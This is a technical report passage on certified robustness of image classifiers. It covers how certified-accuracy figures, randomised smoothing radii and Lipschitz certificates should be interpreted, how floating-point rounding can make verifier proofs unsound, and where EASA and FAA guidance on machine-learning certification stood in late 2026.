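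Others let the radius vary from one input to the next. *Robustness quantification* (2025) increases the perturbation until the prediction changes and reports that value, which avoids deciding which radius is correct. It perturbs the probabilities behind the classifier rather than the pixels. The equivalent for pixels is the largest stable radius around each image. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search for this radius between 0.001 and 0.4, in steps as fine as 0.002. Each query could take up to an hour, and many ran out of time near the radius where results change from proofs to counterexamples.

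A radius for each image is more useful to an assessor than a yes-or-no result at 8/255. If the camera's supplier guarantees errors of at most 3 steps, the assessor can see which images have a proved radius of at least 3 steps. The guarantee still has to come from the supplier, since the search measures only the network.

No comparable method exists for the upper limit, the smallest change that would alter an image's true label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task. The practical substitute is to repeat their experiment by making images at the edge of the proposed ball, including some by hand, and asking people to label them.

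## What a certified-accuracy figure says about an image classifier

Once a developer has settled on a radius *r*, the results for a test set usually appear as a single percentage called certified accuracy. An image counts towards it only if the classifier gives the correct label and the image has a certificate, a guarantee that the label stays the same for every change smaller than *r*:

certified accuracy at *r* = (images with the correct label and a certificate of at least *r*) / (all test images)

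A misclassified input does not count toward certified accuracy, even if its label is stable. At *r* = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, and the figure never rises as *r* grows.

*Lipschitz Thinking* distinguishes certified accuracy from robust accuracy, the probability that the classifier is both correct and stable at radius *r* on an input drawn at random from a population. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly, because the test set is only a finite sample of the population and a certification method may miss images that are stable.

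### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

A deterministic certificate is a proof. The verifiers in earlier sections produce such proofs one query at a time, but a network with a known Lipschitz constant *L* gives them almost for free. For the L2 distance, the certificate is:

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · *L*)

The √2 is needed because one change to the image can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time. If *L* is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.5 and 1.7, the certificate is 0.8 / 1.414, or about 0.57.

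A probabilistic certificate comes from random sampling and has a small chance of being wrong. Randomised smoothing is the main way to get one. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for L2 changes.

### The radius in randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier *g* from any base classifier *f*. To classify an image, *g* makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that *f* gives most often.

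Suppose *f* gives the noisy copies label A with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up, label B, with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. Changing the image by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. The radius is calculated from the largest possible change in the vote.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the side that the cloud is leaving. Only distances along δ then matter. Let Φ(*t*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The boundary of A initially lies Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) standard deviations ahead of the cloud's centre, and the change moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. The same reasoning for B gives:

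probability of A after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − ‖δ‖/σ)

probability of B after the change ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Label A is sure to win while the first bound is above the second. Since Φ is an increasing function, it is enough to compare the expressions inside it, which gives the radius:

‖δ‖ < *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

For example, if σ is 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.05, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.64, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.93, or 0.73. In practice, Cohen and colleagues replace *p*<sub>B</sub> with its largest possible value, 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>. This simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>), which gives 0.64. On a 32-by-32 colour photograph, a change of that size could move one pixel value by 163 brightness steps or all 3,072 values by about 3 steps each.

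The proof assumes nothing about how *f* works, so smoothing can use networks far too large for a verifier. If the two probabilities are all that is known about *f*, no larger radius can be certified. A particular *g* may still be much more stable than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues construct one that gives the same answer for every input, although the formula gives it an arbitrarily small radius.

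### Sampling, abstention and the failure probability

Nobody can calculate *p*<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program runs *f* on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then on a much larger fresh batch to compute a lower confidence limit for *p*<sub>A</sub>. If *f* labels 9,000 of 10,000 copies "cat", the limit is about 0.890 and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.61. If the limit is one half or less, the program abstains, and the image does not count towards certified accuracy.

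The confidence limit fails with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001, so for each image there is at most a 0.1% chance that the program returns a radius within which *g* is not stable. Over 10,000 images, one should expect up to ten false certificates, with no way to tell which they are.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for *p*<sub>A</sub> is only 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. With σ at 0.25, certified accuracy is zero at any radius above 0.8, however good the network is.

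The certificate applies only to *g*. The base network *f* may change its label after a tiny change to an image for which *g* has a large certificate, so a product that runs *f* once on each image has no guarantee. An assessor has to check that the product takes the vote, using the same σ as the certificate.

A product that does take the vote can also abstain. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image and on 1% when it used 10,000. They warn that an attacker can make the program abstain by using a change inside the certified ball to bring the vote close to a tie. The guarantee rules out a different winner, but the program may still return no answer.

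This sampling takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by the 2019 method, and instead trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. It reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0 in the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. Before accepting such a large improvement, an assessor would want a proof that the approximation never overstates the radius.

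Even a published proof may concern a different quantity from the one in its theorem. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards some of the noisy copies before the vote. The AuditVotes theorem uses each label's share of the retained copies, while its proof uses the probability that a copy is both retained and given that label. If the method keeps 6,000 of 10,000 copies and labels 5,400 of those "cat", the theorem's quantity is 0.90 and the proof's is 0.54. With σ at 0.5, and ignoring sampling error, these give radii of 0.64 and 0.05.

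### Leading figures from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent deterministic results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its networks have up to two billion parameters and use distance-preserving layers, which keep the Lipschitz bound tight. For smoothing, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) both use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise before classification.

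| Data set | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Certificate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | 81.7% | Deterministic | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 55.8% | Deterministic | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 57.0% | Probabilistic | Sun and colleagues, baseline with σ = 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 28.6% | Probabilistic | Sun and colleagues, baseline with σ = 0.5 |
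| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 41.2% | Deterministic | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | Deterministic | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | Probabilistic | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | Probabilistic | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 56% | Probabilistic | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* |

Progress has been fast. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0. But the radii are still small. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, moves each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders for the L∞ radius of 8/255 on the same data set.

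The rows of the table describe more than one classifier. Adding more noise allows certificates at larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the baseline with σ at 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 86.6% but no certificates at a radius of 1.0. With σ at 1.0, its certified accuracy at that radius was 19.3%, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 48.0%. Sun and colleagues' own method, which uses a second smoothed classifier to pick the noise level for each image, has a certified accuracy of 45.3% at 0.5 and still has certificates at 2.5, but its ordinary accuracy is 70.5%. Hu and colleagues likewise trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii. A buyer should therefore ask for one classifier's full curve of certified accuracy against radius, including its ordinary accuracy.

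### What follows from 62% on 1,000 images

Suppose a supplier reports a certified accuracy of 62% at an L2 radius of 0.5 on 1,000 images.

The safest conclusion is about the 620 images themselves. If the certificates are deterministic, the classifier labels each of these images correctly and keeps the label under every change smaller than 0.5, as long as rounding on the real hardware does not break the proof. If the certificates come from smoothing with α = 0.001, a few may be false. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this. Applying it here gives 95% confidence that *g* is correct and stable on at least 61.6% of the 1,000 images.

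That correction covers the random noise but not the choice of images. To draw a conclusion about a population, one treats the 1,000 images as a random sample from it. The standard lower confidence limit for 620 successes in 1,000 trials is about 59%, so with 95% confidence the classifier is correct and certifiable at this radius on at least 59% of the population. With 100 images the limit would be about 53%, and with 10,000 about 61%. Accounting for false certificates from smoothing lowers the limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

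The calculation is valid only if the images are independent draws from the target population. Suppose the 1,000 images are video frames, 20 from each of 50 drives, and all frames from the same drive give the same result. The sample then contains only 50 independent observations, and the lower limit drops to about 49%. The limit is also invalid if the supplier tried twenty networks on these images and reported the best.

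A shift in conditions can matter even more. If 80% of the test images show daylight and the rest show night, and 70% of the daylight images and 30% of the night images are certified, the total is 62%. For a fleet that drives half its hours at night, the expected figure is 50%.

Certified accuracy doesn't show how the classifier behaves on the other 380 images. It may mislabel some of them. For others, a change inside the ball may alter a correct label, or the label may be stable but the method can't prove it. If ordinary accuracy is 80%, the classifier mislabels 200 of the 380 images, and the remaining 180 are correct but uncertified.

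The 62% figure is also not the chance that the classifier withstands a given perturbation, because an image cannot be certified if even one perturbation in the ball changes its classification. Meng and colleagues make the related point that a worst-case result gives no information about what share of inputs would fail.

A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside its ball, including some that are small by another distance measure. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), an L2 certificate of radius *r* on *d* pixel values covers L∞ changes only up to *r*/√*d*. For a radius of 0.5 and 3,072 values, that is about 2.3 brightness steps. Covering the commonly used 8 steps would take an L2 radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 Sun and colleagues' method certifies only 8.8% of CIFAR-10.

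### A certificate for a new image

A deployed classifier can compute a certificate for an unlabelled image. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant throughout the ball, but not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label with a vote share of 0.75 for every input, so every input gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong.

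Test data can help here, but certified accuracy leaves out the number of wrong predictions that have certificates. Suppose that, besides the 620 correct images with certificates, another 80 of the 1,000 test images have certificates for wrong labels. Then 620 of 700 certified predictions, or 89%, are correct. Under the same sampling conditions as before, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of certified predictions in the population are correct. But the same certified accuracy is compatible with as many as 380 wrong certificates, in which case 62% of certified predictions in the test set would be correct. Suppliers should therefore also report the number of wrong predictions with certificates.

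### Global robustness with an abstaining class

All of the statements so far depend on particular images or on a sample of them. A global property would cover every pair of inputs, but it fails wherever two classes meet. The way around this is to let the classifier abstain. Cullen and colleagues give the definition, where *F* returns either a class or "abstain":

for all *x* and *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε, *F*(*x*) = *F*(*x*′), or at least one of them is "abstain"

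A Lipschitz network can meet this condition by construction. It computes a certificate for each input and abstains when the certificate is ε or less. Any input it classifies is therefore more than ε from the nearest input that would get a different class. This guarantee also holds for images not yet collected, so it is closer to ISO/IEC's idea of stability over a whole domain than any number of local proofs.

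However, a network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, and so does one that always gives the same wrong answer. To judge whether the network is useful, the developer has to measure the share of test images it answers correctly. With this abstention rule, that share is the certified accuracy at ε, so the question of how the test images were sampled applies here too. The system around the classifier also needs a safe response to "abstain", such as handing control to a person.

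### Reliability arguments

Safety engineers usually want to know how often a system will fail in use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, build their argument on the probability of failure on demand (pfd), a measure from the safety standard IEC 61508. For a classifier, they define it as:

pfd = the sum, over all inputs *x*, of (probability that *x* occurs in use) × (1 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right)

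If the inputs are grouped into small regions, the classifier's overall failure rate in use is the share of use in each region times the failure rate there, summed over the regions. A local proof around a correctly labelled image shows that the failure rate in the ball around it is zero, as long as that label is correct for every image in the ball. But a new camera image will rarely fall inside a ball around a stored one, so these proofs establish very little about the overall failure rate.

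Zhao and colleagues therefore use proofs as one source of initial confidence and add evidence from operation. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial prior belief and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and the system then handles 3,000 demands without a failure. How confident can the assessor be that the pfd is at most 0.001? The worst case puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001 and the remaining 10% just above 0.001:

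0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.993

The confidence rises from at least 90% to at least 99.3%. The calculation assumes that demands are independent and that the network and its conditions of use do not change. Zhao and colleagues list justifying these assumptions as an open problem.

The initial 90% is the weak point, because no rule converts "62% certified at 0.5" into a degree of belief about the pfd. Ordinary errors are also a bigger obstacle than perturbations. Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network mislabels 7.3% of unaltered test images. If every wrong label counted as a failure, its pfd on such images would be about 0.073, or 73 times the target in the example.

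### When classes overlap

Zhao and colleagues separate out the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Some errors are unavoidable when, for instance, people disagree about the label of the same image, and the Bayes error is then above zero. Requiring predictions to be stable further lowers the highest accuracy a classifier could achieve.

In a toy example, a classifier receives one measurement. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 10, class B is spread evenly from 9 to 19, and the two are equally common. Between 9 and 10 the classes are indistinguishable, so the best possible accuracy is 95%. If the label must also stay the same within a radius of 1, every input within 1 of the boundary fails, which removes another 10% of cases. No classifier can then have a robust accuracy above 85%, and a better verifier would not raise that limit. For real images the limit is unknown,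 so an assessor cannot tell from a certified accuracy of 62% how much of the shortfall better training could remove.

### Are certificates any use for security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates are too weak to support claims about security and may do harm. A certificate measures the distance from whatever image the classifier receives to the nearest change of class, so an image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too. Attackers can also use published certificates to learn where not to search, or choose a kind of change that the certificate does not cover, such as a rotation. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater" because a customer who hears "guaranteed" may drop other protections.

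They accept the reply that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but they think the way people present certificates makes false confidence likely.

A stronger reply is available when the attacker is limited. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5 and the altered image has a certificate above 0.5. The original image lies inside the altered image's certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same label. We can't tell from the certificate whether an attack took place, but we can rule out that an attack within that limit changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues concede that certificates work against an attacker with a known limit.

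Which side is right therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the limit. Usually nobody can when the attackers are human, so Cullen and colleagues have the better case there.

### Sentences to sign and sentences to refuse

For the supplier's 62%, with deterministic certificates, an assessor could sign these sentences:

- "On the 620 images listed in the annex, this version of the classifier gives the correct label and keeps it under every change with an L2 size below 0.5."
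- "If the 1,000 test images are independent random draws from the population of images in use, then with 95% confidence the classifier is correct and stable at this radius on at least 59% of that population."
- "When the classifier reports a certificate of 0.5 for a new image, every image closer than 0.5 gets the same label."

The evidence does not support these:

- "The classifier resists 62% of attacks." The figure counts images, and an attacker may use changes outside the ball.
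- "The other 38% of images are vulnerable." Some of them may be stable without a certificate.
- "This new image has a certificate, so its label is correct." The certificate would be equally valid for a wrong label.

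## When the verified network and the running network compute different numbers

A deterministic certificate usually applies to the network as an exact formula over real numbers. The computer that runs the network rounds the result of nearly every operation, so its scores differ slightly from the exact ones and occasionally lead to a different label.

Verifiers use real numbers because their proofs rely on ordinary algebra. The sensitivity proof for the small network in earlier sections used the fact that (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) equals 2*x*₁ − 1, so *x*₂ cancels. A computer rounds each bracket separately, so the cancellation may leave a small remainder. The model file also doesn't specify how the machine will do the arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that formats such as ONNX lack the necessary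 detail. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations.

### Why the order of addition matters

Networks commonly run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2<sup>24</sup>), but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore has no effect, because the result rounds back down:

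(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums give 1.

Ordinary networks seldom mix numbers of such different sizes, so the discrepancies are usually tiny. But a neuron may add thousands of products, and a parallel processor splits that sum into parts. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On some machines it varies from one run to the next.

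Rounding can break a property even when the order of operations is fixed. Over the real numbers, the activation function SoftSign, *x* / (1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* rises. Manino and colleagues show that the 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 at *x* = 15 but about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.00000286, because the denominator rounds up. A proof that SoftSign is monotonic over the real numbers therefore doesn't hold for the program.

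### Two kinds of soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a verifier sound. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed machine could produce.

Accounting for the verifier's own rounding secures only theoretical soundness. The usual technique is interval arithmetic that rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. In the earlier three-term sum, a verifier that adds 1 first gets a range of 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting then gives 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers. A verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1, with no rounding. This is correct for real numbers, but it excludes the 0 that a machine using the other order returns. Running the verifier in unlimited precision would not help, since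 it would also return 1.

Interval bounds cover the machine's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the machine. If the order is unknown, they may not. The verifier could search for the order that gives the most extreme result, but *No Soundness in the Real World* conjectures that this search is NP-hard.

### False proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration of the problem. They trained robust classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be complete, and ran them with several PyTorch implementations of the same layers. For each implementation, they found images that the verifier had certified as robust but that the running network labelled differently after a perturbation within the permitted radius. The result shows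 that a counterexample can be specific to one implementation, because each implementation rounds differently. It does not suggest that a typical proof is false, since these images lay extremely close to the point where the verifier's answer changes.

*No Soundness in the Real World* examines networks deliberately built to exploit the difference. The team altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One altered version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The team tried eight verifiers on five altered networks, and each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two kinds of network. The paper concludes that no verifier known to the team is practically sound, and it does not offer one.

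Murray looked for false certificates from a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code is formally proved correct. On three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers that nobody had tampered with, Murray found false certificates at L2 radii of 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search over 8-bit images found none. After Murray altered the weights, the same search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks, up to 7.9% of those issued. Each altered network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

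The risk from rounding therefore depends on where the weights came from. A company that trained its own 32-bit network probably faces little risk at ordinary radii, but one that bought or downloaded its network should not assume the same, because neither good test accuracy nor a real-number proof would expose tampering with the weights.

### Borderline counterexamples in the 2025 competition

Rounding can also cast doubt on counterexamples. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, which they had not seen in earlier rounds. They scored the results twice, first requiring a violation on the evaluation machine, then also accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to 0.000001. The table shows how many results they counted as incorrect or as lacking a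 valid counterexample.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

A more lenient rule produces more errors because each newly accepted counterexample counts as an error for every tool that reported a proof of the same property. For all five tools, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose. NeuralSAT's proofs, for example, fell from 1,382 to 1,370.

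The 12 additional errors for NeuralSAT are therefore poor evidence of bugs. In these cases, some output comes within a millionth of the limit, so the proof may be correct for the exact property while the counterexample violates only a relaxed version of it. SobolBox's total is even weaker evidence about proofs because SobolBox is a sampling tool with no claimed soundness guarantee.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts under their 2026 rule, which fixes the version of ONNX Runtime, are reproducible but still depend on the implementation, because the reference output is rounded.

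### Testing the verifiers

Some false proofs come from ordinary programming errors, which two of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, help to catch.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to train networks that contain hidden counterexamples. In the version used in the 2025 competition, every property has a counterexample, so a reported proof almost certainly reveals a bug. The benchmark has exposed bugs in leading verifiers, but a tool that never reports a proof would pass it.

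SAT ReLU tests whether a verifier misses counterexamples that exist or reports ones that don't. It consists of 100 small ReLU networks, each built from a randomly generated logical formula. Some combination of true and false values satisfies 50 of the formulas, and the other 50 cannot be satisfied. Each network input ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. One output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the other rises above 0 if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

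A verifier can also test itself. ACT, a 2026 entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the limits it has computed. Such tests can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out. Ladner and colleagues still count ten incorrect or unsupported results for ACT, along with 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth.

### Accounting for rounding in the proof

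One remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, including how it rounds each operation. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so this approach isn't ready for whole networks.

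A more practical remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property. Suppose engineers have shown that the machine's output for the small network is always within 0.0001 of the exact output. If a verifier then proves that the exact *y* stays above 0.3001, the machine's output must stay above 0.3, the boundary of class A. The network has this stronger property at every radius below 0.14995, which is only slightly less than the original limit of 0.15.

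The hard part is justifying the 0.0001, because it has to cover every input in the domain and running the network on a few thousand inputs gives only an estimate. The competition's tolerance would be no better, because the organisers chose it to settle disputes about counterexamples.

Murray's method calculates the margin. An ordinary Lipschitz check requires the highest score to lead each rival by more than *L*ε, where *L* limits how fast that lead can change. Murray adds a term *E* for rounding:

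lead > *L*ε + *E*

*E* bounds the combined effect of rounding at the sample and at any other point in the ball. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

The next table compares the certified accuracy of Murray's method and GPUPoly on three image data sets. GPUPoly is part of an established verifier called ERAN that also accounts for floating-point rounding. Murray used a modified version of GPUPoly that undercounts 32-bit rounding, which works in GPUPoly's favour, and gave it a smaller set of changes to certify.

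| Data set | Murray: real numbers | Murray: 32-bit | Murray: 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly: real numbers | GPUPoly: 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

Accounting for rounding removes few of Murray's certificates on MNIST but more than half of those for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. This is mainly because rounding error grows with the size of the input, while *L*ε grows with the radius, and CIFAR-10 images are very large compared with the radius of 0.141. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure how much the 32-bit outputs differ recovers about half of the lost certificates. GPUPoly loses more because its analysis adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances build up from layer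 to layer.

Neither tool loses any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither can certify any images in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit failure is a serious gap because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray's theory also assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately to the nearest value, so it does not yet cover chips that fuse several operations into one.

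### Changing the arithmetic or fixing the software

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating-point numbers by using quantised networks. Integer sums give the same result in any order, provided they do not overflow, so the verifier's arithmetic can match the machine's exactly. However, the developer may lose some accuracy and has to verify the quantised network itself.

Another option is to keep floating-point numbers but fix the hardware, the software version, the batch size and the order of every sum. *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries with reproducible operations exist, but at a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". A reproducible machine can still return the same wrong label every time, so the verifier still has to follow the machine's arithmetic or leave a justified margin.

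### Proofs that a second program can check

Checkable proofs address errors in the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a proof as a tree that a simple program can check. Each fork records a case split, and each leaf records how to combine the remaining conditions into a contradiction.

For the small network, suppose the verifier must rule out *y* ≤ 0.3 in the box where *x*₁ is at least 0.7 and *x*₂ is at most 0.3. It splits on the second neuron. If that neuron returns 0, then *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the neuron is active, then *y* = 2*x*₁ − 1, which is at least 2(0.7) − 1 = 0.4. Both cases contradict *y* ≤ 0.3. The checker only repeats this arithmetic and confirms that the two cases cover every possibility. If rounding led the verifier to a false contradiction, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

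The main drawback of proof production is the size of the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that removes recorded facts the proof does not need. This makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

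The checker also has to be trustworthy. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding may affect it too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a separate checker that computes exactly, although its developers had verified only parts of it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also proposes using exact fractions to check the output of untrusted solvers. Checkers can contain errors. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers for general logic solvers.

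Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement the verifier was given to prove. If that statement assumes exact real arithmetic, the developer still needs a margin for rounding error in the running network.

### What an assessor should record

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, settings, external solvers, and results on problems with known answers | Bugs can be specific to a version or setting |
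| Arithmetic of the proof | Number type in the query, such as `real`, and the precision and processor the verifier used | A tool may handle rounding soundly on one type of processor only |
| Model | A hash of the file and its ONNX version | The proof applies to one set of weights |
| Running system | Number format, hardware, software library, and inputs per batch | Each can change the precision or the order of addition |
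| Margin for rounding | Its size and the calculation behind it | A measured error is not an upper limit |
| Counterexamples | The exact input, and the output on both the test machine and the product | A borderline violation may appear on only one of them |

If the supplier later moves the same model file to another chip, the real-number proof remains valid, but the supplier has to justify the margin again because the margin depends on the hardware.

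## What aviation certification guidance asks of a robustness claim

A company that wants to use a neural network in an aircraft needs approval from a certification authority, such as EASA in Europe or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. A robustness proof helps only if it is evidence for something the authority asks the company to show. Both authorities are still deciding what to ask for, so in late 2026 applicants have to work from advisory papers, a proposal and an unfinished industry standard.

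### Where the documents stand

The most detailed text on robustness is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, 2024). It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2), if the network stops learning before approval. EASA presents the paper as a first set of objectives, most with "anticipated" means of compliance, rather than as definitive guidance, but may still refer to it in individual certification projects.

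The objectives quoted below come from Issue 2 of EASA's guidance. EASA released a newer version in June 2026 that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation), according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

EASA took its first step towards rules with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to November 10, 2025. In it EASA proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology, so they are unlikely to prescribe a particular kind of proof. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

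Industry is writing its own standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its partner SAE International calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August 2025, mentions about 1,800 comments on the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a new target of December 31, 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

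The FAA's main document is its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan for the agency's own work. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service.

| Document | State in late 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Newer version out since June 2026 | Advisory |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March; EASA's responses still pending in September | Proposed |
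| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Voluntary once published, unless an authority builds it into its rules |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Agency plan; no requirements for applicants |

None of these documents is binding, but an applicant must still show under the general aviation rules that the aircraft is safe, whether or not any rule mentions neural networks.

### From flight conditions to network inputs

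EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) contains the conditions in which the whole system has to work. The operational design domain (ODD) refines these for the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the network. Many other documents use "ODD" for the whole system, so an assessor has to check which level a claim refers to. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats both definitions as central to learning assurance, EASA's term for the evidence that training has produced an adequate network.

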